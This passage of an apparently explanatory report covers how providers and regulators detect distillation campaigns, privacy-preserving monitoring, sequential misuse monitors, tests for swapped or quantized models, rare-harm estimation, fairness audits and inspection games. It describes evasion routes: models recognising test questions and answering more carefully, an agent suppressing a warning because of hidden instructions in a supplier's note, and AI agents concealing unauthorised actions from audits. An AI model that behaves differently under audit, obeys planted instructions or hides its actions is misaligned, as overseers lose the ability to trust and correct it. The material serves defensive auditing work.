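To test for coordinated timing, the provider could count how often one account in the group stops just as another takes over. It would then shift each account's history by a random number of whole weeks, which preserves daily and weekly habits, and count again. If none of 999 repetitions produces as many handovers as the real data, the p-value is 0.001. A service failure or a new model can make unrelated customers change their behaviour at the same time, so the provider should run the same test on honest groups over the same dates. MiniMax's move to a new model within 24 hours is strong evidence only if ordinary customers switch more slowly.

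Even a clearly coordinated group may be a legitimate business, so a person has to review it, and can look for an innocent explanation and ask for proof of identity. Anthropic sometimes requires such proof from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from unsupported countries, and bans those that fail to provide it. Showing that accounts act together is easier than showing that they are collecting training data, and identifying the company behind them is harder still. OpenAI stopped the July campaign without knowing whether it faced one actor or several.

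### Summaries that protect privacy

A provider can't have employees read millions of private conversations to look for patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses instead.

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its topic and language. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
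2. The system converts these notes into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A language model writes a title and a description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. The system removes clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with broad topics and move to narrower ones.

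To measure Clio's accuracy, its developers generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort conversations with clear topics, but it is weaker evidence that Clio would detect a rare campaign among millions of similar requests.

Anthropic has succeeded at this at least once. In 2024, it used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordinated pattern did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

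Removing small clusters protects privacy but can also hide an operator with only a few accounts. Differential privacy offers a more precise trade-off. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to produce Clio-like summaries in which any one user's data has only a limited effect on the result. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of accounts in a group. If each account has a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon$, a group of 5,000 has one of $5{,}000\,\varepsilon$, which is practically no protection. A large campaign can therefore still show up in the summaries while individual users remain protected.

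Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, designed a related method for models that operate a computer. A language model summarises each interaction, guided by a list of possible harms, and then summarises those summaries for a human reviewer. One target is click farms, which generate fake clicks on advertisements or posts and whose purpose becomes obvious in an overview of thousands of individually harmless clicks. A provider could apply the method to all the interactions of a linked group of accounts, but the first summary may leave out a detail that matters only in combination with others.

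### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Most safety filters check each request separately. A monitor with memory also uses the user's earlier requests, and researchers have started to measure how much this helps.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of prohibited tasks divided into steps that look harmless, covering questions, image generation and tasks for AI agents. Without a separate monitor, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to stop these tasks in 87% of cases on average. The researchers then added a small language model that reassessed the whole sequence after every step. With carefully written instructions, this monitor stopped 93%, more than the reasoning model o3-mini did in the same role. The small model remained effective when the sequence contained unrelated requests.

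*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that, in such tests, blocking a strong model achieves little if a weak model can do the task alone. Brown and colleagues therefore chose questions that frontier models consistently refuse and weaker open models can't answer. They conclude that defences with memory are a promising way to stop users from getting the answers piece by piece.

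These results don't carry over directly to distillation. In the benchmarks, the steps add up to a recognisable prohibited task, while a distiller's requests may add up only to a large collection of good answers. Accounts also have to be linked first, because if an operator divides its requests evenly among 5,000 accounts, each account's history contains only a five-thousandth of them. False alarms matter too, since a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of a million honest histories gives reviewers 10,000 cases.

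Even a good monitor of conversations would miss the deception in another of Anthropic's cases. A studio in China ran dating apps in which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 real ones, who thought the apps had only human users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play on a companion app. The deception depended on how the studio advertised the apps, which was not visible in the conversations.

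### Innocent users and invisible ones

Linking accounts to a proxy service identifies the reseller, which may have many customers. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If a provider attributes all the traffic in such a pool to one company, it will exaggerate that company's campaign and may accuse the wrong company.

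Resellers also use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so a ban can cut off the victim of a theft. University networks and mobile operators can put thousands of unrelated people behind one IP address. The consequences of a mistake depend on how the provider responds. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. An innocent customer would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas an identity check would at least give them a chance to object.

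Grouping requests by content doesn't work if the requests are genuine. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and saving some of the answers for training. Those customers had real and varied tasks, so their requests looked normal. Anthropic also says SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had recorded. A buyer like this needs no account with the provider, so only the seller's accounts leave a trace.

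Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their requests. The provider can still see how much they use the model and when, but it can't search old conversations after it discovers a new pattern. Anthropic has exempted some of these customers from Clio. It also lists abuse of such agreements among the ways researchers linked to foreign states evade its controls. As a compromise, the provider could classify each request as it arrives and store only weekly totals per category. This would preserve some evidence to compare with normal use, but the provider would have to choose the categories in advance.

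### Pooling evidence between providers

An operator can also divide its work among several AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always limited to one AI model. The dating-app studio used models from several providers for different jobs. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected answers about computer security from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them, so each provider saw only part of the operation.

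Suppose four providers each find a group of accounts with a z-score of 2, which is too weak to act on when a provider runs many tests. If all four groups belong to the same operator and the providers' errors are independent, the combined z-score is $(2+2+2+2)/\sqrt{4} = 4$. This reduces the p-value from about 0.02 to 0.00003.

The providers first have to find out that the four groups belong together. They could compare payment details and network addresses, but they are competitors and have promised their customers privacy. Exchanging hashes of the addresses offers little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type, and anyone could hash them all and look up the matches. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies learn which entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. But it can't match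 identifiers that the operator never reuses. One of Alibaba's pools had nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through private homes. In such cases, sharing descriptions of the prompts and the timing may help more.

Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI sent its findings on the July campaign to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The US agencies want companies that route requests between customers and models to share information too, because these companies can see traffic to several providers at once. Providers should probably treat a match from another company as a reason to investigate rather than to ban the customer. Otherwise, one company's false alarm could shut an innocent customer out of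 every major model.

Shared warnings also help less if some providers have weaker safeguards than others. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model, but the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

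## Measuring a deployed system across many outputs

A regulator can look for patterns across many of a model's answers, just as the model's provider can find misuse by looking for patterns across many customers' requests. Rules might require the provider to serve exactly the model that the regulator approved, keep the rate of a certain kind of harmful answer below one in a million, or treat different groups of people equally. No single answer can show a breach of these rules. An odd answer doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model, because language models choose their words partly at random, and one harmful answer is consistent with a rate below one in a million.

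### Comparing a provider's answers with a reference

A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits, but the quantized model answers slightly differently. A provider could also fine-tune the approved model or replace it with a smaller one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to detect such changes with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same source.

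The regulator sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the approved model, several times each. It then measures how similar the answers to each prompt are. Gao and colleagues use the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = s_{\text{ref,ref}} + s_{\text{prov,prov}} - 2\,s_{\text{ref,prov}}.$$

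The first two terms are the average similarity between two reference answers and between two of the provider's answers. The last term uses the average similarity between a reference answer and one of the provider's. If the models are identical, all three averages should be about equal, so the MMD is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20% of positions on average, two of the provider's at 27%, and one of each at 22%. The MMD is then $0.20 + 0.27 - 2 \times 0.22 = 0.03$. To test whether chance could explain this, the regulator repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the MMD.

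In simulations of watermarking and three levels of quantization, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate, using 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source. It was much weaker against the mildest quantization, which reduced each parameter from 32 bits to 16. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia text. A regulator therefore doesn't need to guess what the provider changed.

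Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 of them, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. The test used a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone should produce fewer than one flag among 31 interfaces. They also flagged an interface only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. Perplexity's interfaces failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose interfaces passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

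A flag shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether the difference matters. The cause may be a mistake in the provider's software, for example. On a set of programming tasks, larger MMDs correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. If the regulator allows harmless updates, it could test for changes in particular behaviours instead. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) does this continuously, using the same kind of betting as tests based on e-values.

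The test needs only the model's answers, so a regulator could collect reference answers when it approves a model and compare them with later ones. The regulator would have to keep the prompts secret, because a provider that recognised them could answer them with the approved model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

### Recomputing the provider's answers

A verifier with the approved model's weights can check individual answers instead of comparing averages. Giving the model the same prompt and checking for the same answer is unreliable, because computers round numbers as they add them. The result therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that ran the same prompt through a large model 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different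 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates this noise. For each possible next token $i$, a model calculates a score $\ell_i$. Most software for running models then adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce them. If the provider claims to have picked token $c$, the verifier calculates

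$$d = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c).$$

$d$ is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token as the provider. If two tokens were almost tied, rounding could make the provider pick a different one from the verifier, but $d$ would be tiny. A different model produces more and larger mismatches. The verifier caps extreme values, averages $d$ over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on trusted machines. It can process a whole answer at once, which is several times faster than generating it.

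With the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched when both sides ran the model honestly. More than 95% often matched after minor changes to the provider's set-up, so the evidence comes from the few tokens that didn't. Detecting a model quantized to four bits took about 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Detecting quantization of only the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

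The baseline caused more difficulty. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the largest in the experiments, one software package that an honest provider might use produced deviations about as large as those from quantizing the stored notes. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main baseline. Even so, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the baseline combined several kinds of hardware. A regulator could avoid much of this by specifying which hardware and software a provider may use, or by recording how each approved combination behaves.

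Knowing the seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can only check whether the answers are about as probable as the approved model's usually are. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a check by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until the average probability matched. Their own test still detected the quantized model. They expect other tests that compare only distributions, including the MMD, to be open to manipulation too, but they demonstrated the attack only on the simpler check.

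A more sensitive version compares compressed records of the model's internal activations and needs only about two tokens to detect four-bit quantization. The provider has to store these records as it generates each answer. The records show that the approved model processed the text but not that the model wrote it, so a verifier would do best to use both versions.

Providers could also remove the noise. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that recalculates each short stretch of text in a fixed order before releasing it to the user, and rolls back if the results differ. *MarginGate* (2026) rechecks only the steps at which the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. This made two open models' answers fully repeatable while rechecking 15% and 19% of the steps, though only with deliberate randomness switched off. Both systems are meant to give users consistent answers, but they would also help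 a verifier. If an honest provider's answers were exactly repeatable, a single mismatch would need an explanation. The verifier would probably still need statistics when its hardware differed from the provider's.

### Proving that a harmful answer is rare

Suppose a provider must keep dangerous medical advice below one answer in a million. If the true rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen answers contain no dangerous advice is

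$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This falls to 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, or about 3. After $n$ answers without a failure, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million clean answers. If one of the answers is dangerous, it takes about 4.7 million, and if two are, about 6.3 million.

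Generating three million answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $4,500 at three dollars per million tokens. For a limit of one in a billion, the same test would cost $4.5 million. A person or an automated judge also has to check the answers. If an automated judge misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, the regulator needs 3.75 million clean answers instead of three million. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, people have to review about 3,000 false alarms.

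The test is also difficult for compliant providers to pass. A provider whose true rate is half the limit has a 22% chance of producing three million clean answers, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. The regulator could instead presume compliance and look for evidence of a breach. A provider with a rate of exactly one in a million would produce an average of three dangerous answers in three million. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the regulator could therefore flag a provider only if it found at least seven. It would then catch a provider with twice the permitted rate only 39% of the time. The law has to specify who bears the burden of proof, because the same three million answers may be too few to prove either compliance or a breach.

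These figures are valid only if the tested requests are a random sample of real use. Testing three million variations on one harmless question would show almost nothing about how the system answers the questions people actually ask.

### Forecasting failures from a smaller sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures without running millions of tests. Even if a model's first answer to a question is harmless, the question may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.

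The most dangerous question in a large set is usually more dangerous than the worst in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a simple pattern. If $p_{\max}(n)$ is the elicitation probability of the worst question in a typical set of $n$, then approximately

$$-\ln\bigl(-\ln p_{\max}(n)\bigr) = a + b\ln n.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten most dangerous questions in the test set and extend the line to larger numbers of questions. Suppose the worst of 100 questions typically has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then $-\ln p_{\max}$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 questions has about a one in 460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 has about a one in 60 chance.

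To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over all the sample sizes they tried. About a third of the predictions were too low and so understated the risk. The method also predicted fairly well when instructions to a model would lead it to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

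A legal limit usually concerns the overall rate of harmful answers, not the question most likely to produce one. Small risks add up across many questions. If 100,000 questions each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. When Jones and colleagues predicted this combined risk from 1,000 questions, their predictions were typically off by a factor of about 20. Such predictions are too imprecise to prove that a provider meets a limit of one in a million, but they could still give the provider a warning before release or help the regulator choose which behaviours to test with millions of questions.

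The forecasts also assume that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small trial release. But people who want harmful answers change their questions when the old ones fail, and the paper doesn't test what happens then. The paper's largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000. A provider that tests 1,000 questions and answers a billion requests a day would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million to cover one day.

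### Measuring unequal treatment

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule to look for discrimination in hiring. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, they treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. An automated tool that selects 10% of men and 7% of women fails, because the ratio is 0.7. The tool in the earlier example, which rejects 30% of qualified applicants from one group and 20% from another, has selection rates of 70% and 80%. The ratio is 0.875, so it passes, even though it rejects the first group at one and a half times the rate of the second.

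The rule also ignores the number of applicants. If the first tool selected 10 of 100 men and 7 of 100 women, the z-score would be only about 0.8, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If the second tool handled 10,000 applicants from each group, its z-score would be about 16. The four-fifths rule would flag the first tool and clear the second, even though the evidence of unequal rates is far stronger for the second. A regulator should therefore use the rule together with a significance test.

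The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, whose future is uncertain. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its regulations at the end of July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its part of them in November. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that even without the guidelines, employers could still be liable for unequal outcomes. The statistical problem is the same whichever threshold the law uses.

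A deployed tool makes new decisions every day, and its owner may update it, so one annual test can miss a change. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, adapt the betting method to this situation. An auditor who suspects that the tool rejects group A too often takes one decision about each group at a time and multiplies their imaginary money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y_A - y_B),$$

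where $y$ is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the money grows by a quarter when the tool rejects only the applicant from group A, and shrinks by a quarter when it rejects only the one from group B. As with the earlier bets, an alarm at 20 units has at most a 5% lifetime false-alarm rate.

With rejection rates of 30% and 20%, reaching 20 units takes about 230 pairs of applicants on average. The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust the bet after every result, which makes the audit somewhat longer. If the gap is half as large, the audit takes a little more than four times as long. If the law tolerates a small difference, the auditor subtracts it from $y_A - y_B$, and the length of the audit depends on how far the real gap exceeds it. The auditor could also test the four-fifths rule directly in the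 same way, by betting that 80% of one group's selection rate is higher than the other group's selection rate.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms, while a corrected version usually took longer than the betting method to detect unfairness. The betting method also kept its guarantee when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

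An auditor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to and, if the rule protects only qualified applicants, who was qualified. Judging who was qualified is difficult because employers never see how the people they rejected would have done the job.

### What happened to New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 aims to reveal unequal treatment by requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor audit the tools every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*. The audits compare outcome rates only by race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out. The law sets no maximum difference, so an employer can comply even if its published results are very unequal.

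In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The possible violations were procedural and don't show that any tool discriminated. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

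According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Statistical tests can't help when the verifier doesn't know that a machine made the decisions. Regulators would do better to look for employers that should have published an audit but didn't, for instance by asking vendors of hiring tools for their customer lists.

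### Systems that behave differently under audit

A provider can defeat any of these tests if it can tell the auditor's requests from everyone else's. Volkswagen did this with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced its diesel cars' emissions only during them. Anyone can check an open language model at temperature zero today, because the check doesn't require knowing a seed. But few ordinary customers use that setting, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could serve the correct model at temperature zero and a cheaper one the rest of the time. The model might also recognise artificial test questions and answer them more carefully, even if the provider didn't intend it to.

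The provider could also cheat on a random share of requests, without identifying the auditor. If it uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, the MMD falls to a hundredth of its full value, and the regulator needs about 100 times as many answers. Recomputing individual answers is much more efficient here. If 300 tokens are enough to recognise the cheaper model, the regulator can check each long answer separately, and 22 random answers have a 90% chance of including at least one from that model. The regulator would need a strict cutoff for each answer to correct for running 22 tests.

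### Sampling real traffic and its cost to privacy

The best way to prevent a provider from treating audit requests differently is to check real users' requests, chosen after the provider has answered them. The provider would record every request, answer, seed and setting, and give the regulator a hash of each day's records. The regulator would draw a random sample only after receiving the hash. The provider couldn't tailor its answers to the audit, because it would already have sent them.

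A company could send the user a cheaper model's answer but record the approved model's answer. To detect this, the regulator could send requests from ordinary-looking accounts and check that the answers match the company's records. Customers could check their own answers too.

The privacy cost depends on the rule.

| Rule | Records the regulator needs | What they expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider serves the approved model | About ten long answers if it changed every answer, more if it changed only some | A few users' conversations |
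| Harmful answers stay below one in a million | Three million clean answers | Conversations of a very large number of users |
| The system treats groups equally | Hundreds or thousands of decisions per group | Race, gender, qualifications and other personal details |

It seems reasonable to ask for the consent of the few users whose answers a regulator recomputes, although the sample is no longer random if many refuse. For a limit on rare harm, the regulator could have an automated judge read the conversations inside the provider's systems and release only the number of harmful answers. Adding random noise to this number, as differential privacy requires, would make the test less precise. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for each conversation, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is large when the result can depend on whether there were zero or two harmful answers.

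The regulator could also sample sensitive conversations less often. If it picks medical conversations at a tenth of the usual rate, it has to count each one ten times. Chugg and colleagues show that a betting audit remains valid with such weights but takes longer. Weights can't make up for conversations that can never be selected, such as those the provider has agreed not to store. If these make up a tenth of traffic, a provider could use a cheaper model for that tenth and pass every audit of the rest. The provider could keep totals for these conversations instead, but that would help only if the regulator could verify the counting software.

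## From a statistical alarm to a finding of breach

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 cloud customers for split training runs, and ten of them are cheating. If the test has 90% power, it flags nine of the ten. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 50 of the 990 honest customers. Only nine of the 59 or so flagged customers are guilty, so each has about a 15% chance of being guilty.

It is easy to assume that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is right 95% of the time. But the 5% is the share of honest customers that the test flags, and here honest customers outnumber cheaters by 99 to 1. In terms of odds,

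$$\text{odds of guilt after the alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = \frac{2}{11}.$$

### Adding a second test

The regulator can give the flagged customers a second test that uses different evidence. If it has the same power and false-alarm rate as the first test, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the odds of guilt rise by another factor of 18, to 36 to 11, or a probability of 77%. With a 1% false-alarm rate in the second test, the probability would be 94%. However, requiring a customer to fail both tests raises the share of cheaters missed from 10% to 19%.

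The result depends heavily on how common cheating is.

| Share of parties that cheat | Probability of guilt after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 20% | 82% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the handful of companies that train frontier models. A verifier can avoid guessing by reporting only that the evidence is 18 times as likely if a company cheated as if it complied. Whoever decides the case must then choose a prior probability of cheating and justify it.

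The second test helps much less if it has the same sources of error as the first. Suppose half the false alarms came from electricity meters that read high, and the second test uses the same meters. About 26 honest customers and eight guilty ones would then fail both tests, so a customer who failed both would have only a 24% chance of being guilty. Checkpoints from the training run would be better evidence for the second test, because a faulty meter can't affect them.

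Similar tests can also miss the same violations. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) considers an AI agent that suppresses a warning because of instructions hidden in a supplier's note. A second agent from the same model family would tend to follow the same instructions, while another vendor's model or a program with fixed rules would be more independent. The paper supports this with analysis but no experiment.

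A weak first test can still be worth running, because it helps inspectors decide where to look. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) describes a city that linked its departments' records to predict violations and made its inspections five times as effective. But people have to review the flags. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator with few human reviewers and find that a partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. In the example, 50 of the 59 reviews would be of honest customers.

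### What remains unknown after an alarm

If a developer's 100 jobs are understated by 3% on average, aggregate evidence may make the regulator almost certain that the total is wrong without letting it identify a single false report. The regulator also can't tell who caused the error. An engineer might have hidden a private project from management, management might have ordered the understatement, or a supplier's logging software might have a bug.

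The direction of the errors provides some evidence of intent, because honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the developer. If 32 of 40 independent errors made the developer appear to use less computing, and honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the p-value would be about 0.0001. But a single bug can push every record in the same direction, so the regulator would also want to know whether anyone noticed the bug and chose not to fix it, or whether the errors began when the audit method changed. Logs may not show intent either. Anthropic mistakenly let its graders read its models' reasoning, and a log would have looked the same if someone had done it on purpose.

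Lawmakers can make some of these questions less important by simply forbidding developers to exceed a total. The regulator then has to prove only the excess, and intent affects the size of the penalty. Such a rule is fair if the developer can measure the total accurately, but harsh if even a careful developer can know it only to within 30%.

### From a question to a finding

Baker and colleagues describe several responses to ambiguous findings in an international agreement. The verifier can ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, as in some arms control treaties. It can investigate the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, for example by inspecting more of its chips. If this isn't enough, it can use methods that the agreement would not normally allow, up to reading the developer's code.

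The following example shows how this could work for the developer with ten jobs on ten cloud accounts. It divides the burden of proof in one of several reasonable ways.

| Step | What happens | Who has to show what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | The regulator reports that the accounts' combined total exceeds $10^{26}$ FLOP. The developer answers that it trained ten unrelated models. | The regulator shows that an agreed test raised the alarm. The developer gives an explanation that someone could check. |
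| Extra data | The regulator asks for the weights at the start and end of each job. | The developer supplies the records that its explanation implies should exist. |
| Challenge inspection | The developer says it deleted the weights. Inspectors search its storage and interview staff at short notice. | The regulator states specific grounds for suspicion. The developer gives access. |
| Finding | An independent panel decides whether the ten jobs were one run. | The regulator proves the breach, unless the developer blocked the inspection. |

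The developer should have to explain more in the first two steps, because it has the records and the consequences of losing are small. Once a penalty is possible, the regulator should bear the burden of proof. An alarm that leaves an 85% chance of innocence justifies questioning the developer, but not fining it.

A developer could try to avoid a finding of breach by refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a procedural violation in itself, and note that verifiers may also presume from it that a substantive violation occurred, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption is necessary because refusal would otherwise be the developer's best defence. It should apply only to records that the rules required the developer to keep.

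A prohibited training run may finish while experts are still deliberating. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation, though Baker and colleagues warn that this could be very costly. If a pause costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm from a real breach, it pays off on average once the probability of a breach exceeds 5%. A single alarm could therefore justify a short pause, though not a penalty.

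Some cheaters might commit many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. Baker and colleagues suggest that the enforcing parties could impose part of the normal penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. This would deter such a strategy but also punish some honest parties, so it seems suitable only after several independent alarms.

### Why inspectors and cheaters both randomise

A developer that knows about a statistical test can choose whether to cheat, and how, according to its chance of getting caught. Ordinary statistics leaves out this choice and treats a breach as a fact that a test might uncover. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) therefore extends the statistical problem into a game between the inspector and the inspected party. One of its two main examples is the kind of accounting that nuclear inspectors use. *Inspection games in arms control*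 (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal result as an inspection scheme that leads the inspected party to obey the rules.

In a simple version, a developer gains $g$ from a breach that nobody inspects and loses $b$ if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the regulator $c$ and always finds a breach in time to prevent the harm. If a breach goes undetected, the regulator loses $h$, which is larger than $c$.

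Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies and the inspections are a waste of money. If the regulator then stops inspecting, the developer cheats, and the regulator wants to inspect again. The game is stable only when each side acts at random with a probability that leaves the other with no better option. If the regulator inspects with probability $p$, the developer gains nothing on average from cheating when

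$$(1-p)\,g - p\,b = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{g}{g+b}.$$

If the developer cheats with probability $q$, the regulator is indifferent when the inspection cost $c$ equals the expected harm $qh$, so $q = c/h$.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Inspection probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

Higher penalties can therefore replace inspections. But the developer's probability of cheating, $c/h$, doesn't depend on the penalty. If the law doubles the fine, a regulator that wants to save money inspects less often until cheating is as attractive as before.

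The regulator can do better by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating, a promise to inspect with a probability of 11% would make cheating unprofitable, and a rational developer would always comply. The promise is hard to keep because the regulator would have to pay for inspections that find nothing, year after year, while politicians question the spending. A law or treaty that fixes the number of inspections would help.

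Penalties also have limits. If a prohibited training run would give a company an advantage worth 10 billion dollars and the largest fine is one billion, the regulator would need to inspect with a probability of 91% to deter it. Fines matter even less to a government. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a developer that may be penalized even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

Inspectors also have to decide when to use a limited number of inspections. Melvin Dresher devised a game about this, which von Stengel (2014) generalises. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two years, the developer can cheat at most once, and the developer loses as much if it is caught as it gains if it isn't. If the developer knows which year the inspection will happen, it can cheat in the other, so the inspector's best strategy is to randomise, inspecting in the first year with probability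 one third. The developer's best reply is to cheat in the first year with probability one third, and otherwise to cheat in the second year only if the inspection has already happened. The developer then gets away with cheating in 44% of cases, gets caught in 11% and complies in 44%. The inspector could do much better if the developer couldn't tell whether the inspection had already happened.

### When more auditing leads to more concealment

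In the simple game, an inspector who looks in the right place always finds the breach. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden drop this assumption in an October 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* In their model, a provider sets an AI agent's objective, and the agent can take an authorised or unauthorised action and spend effort on hiding what it did. According to Market Business News, more frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules but give those that still break them a stronger incentive to conceal it.

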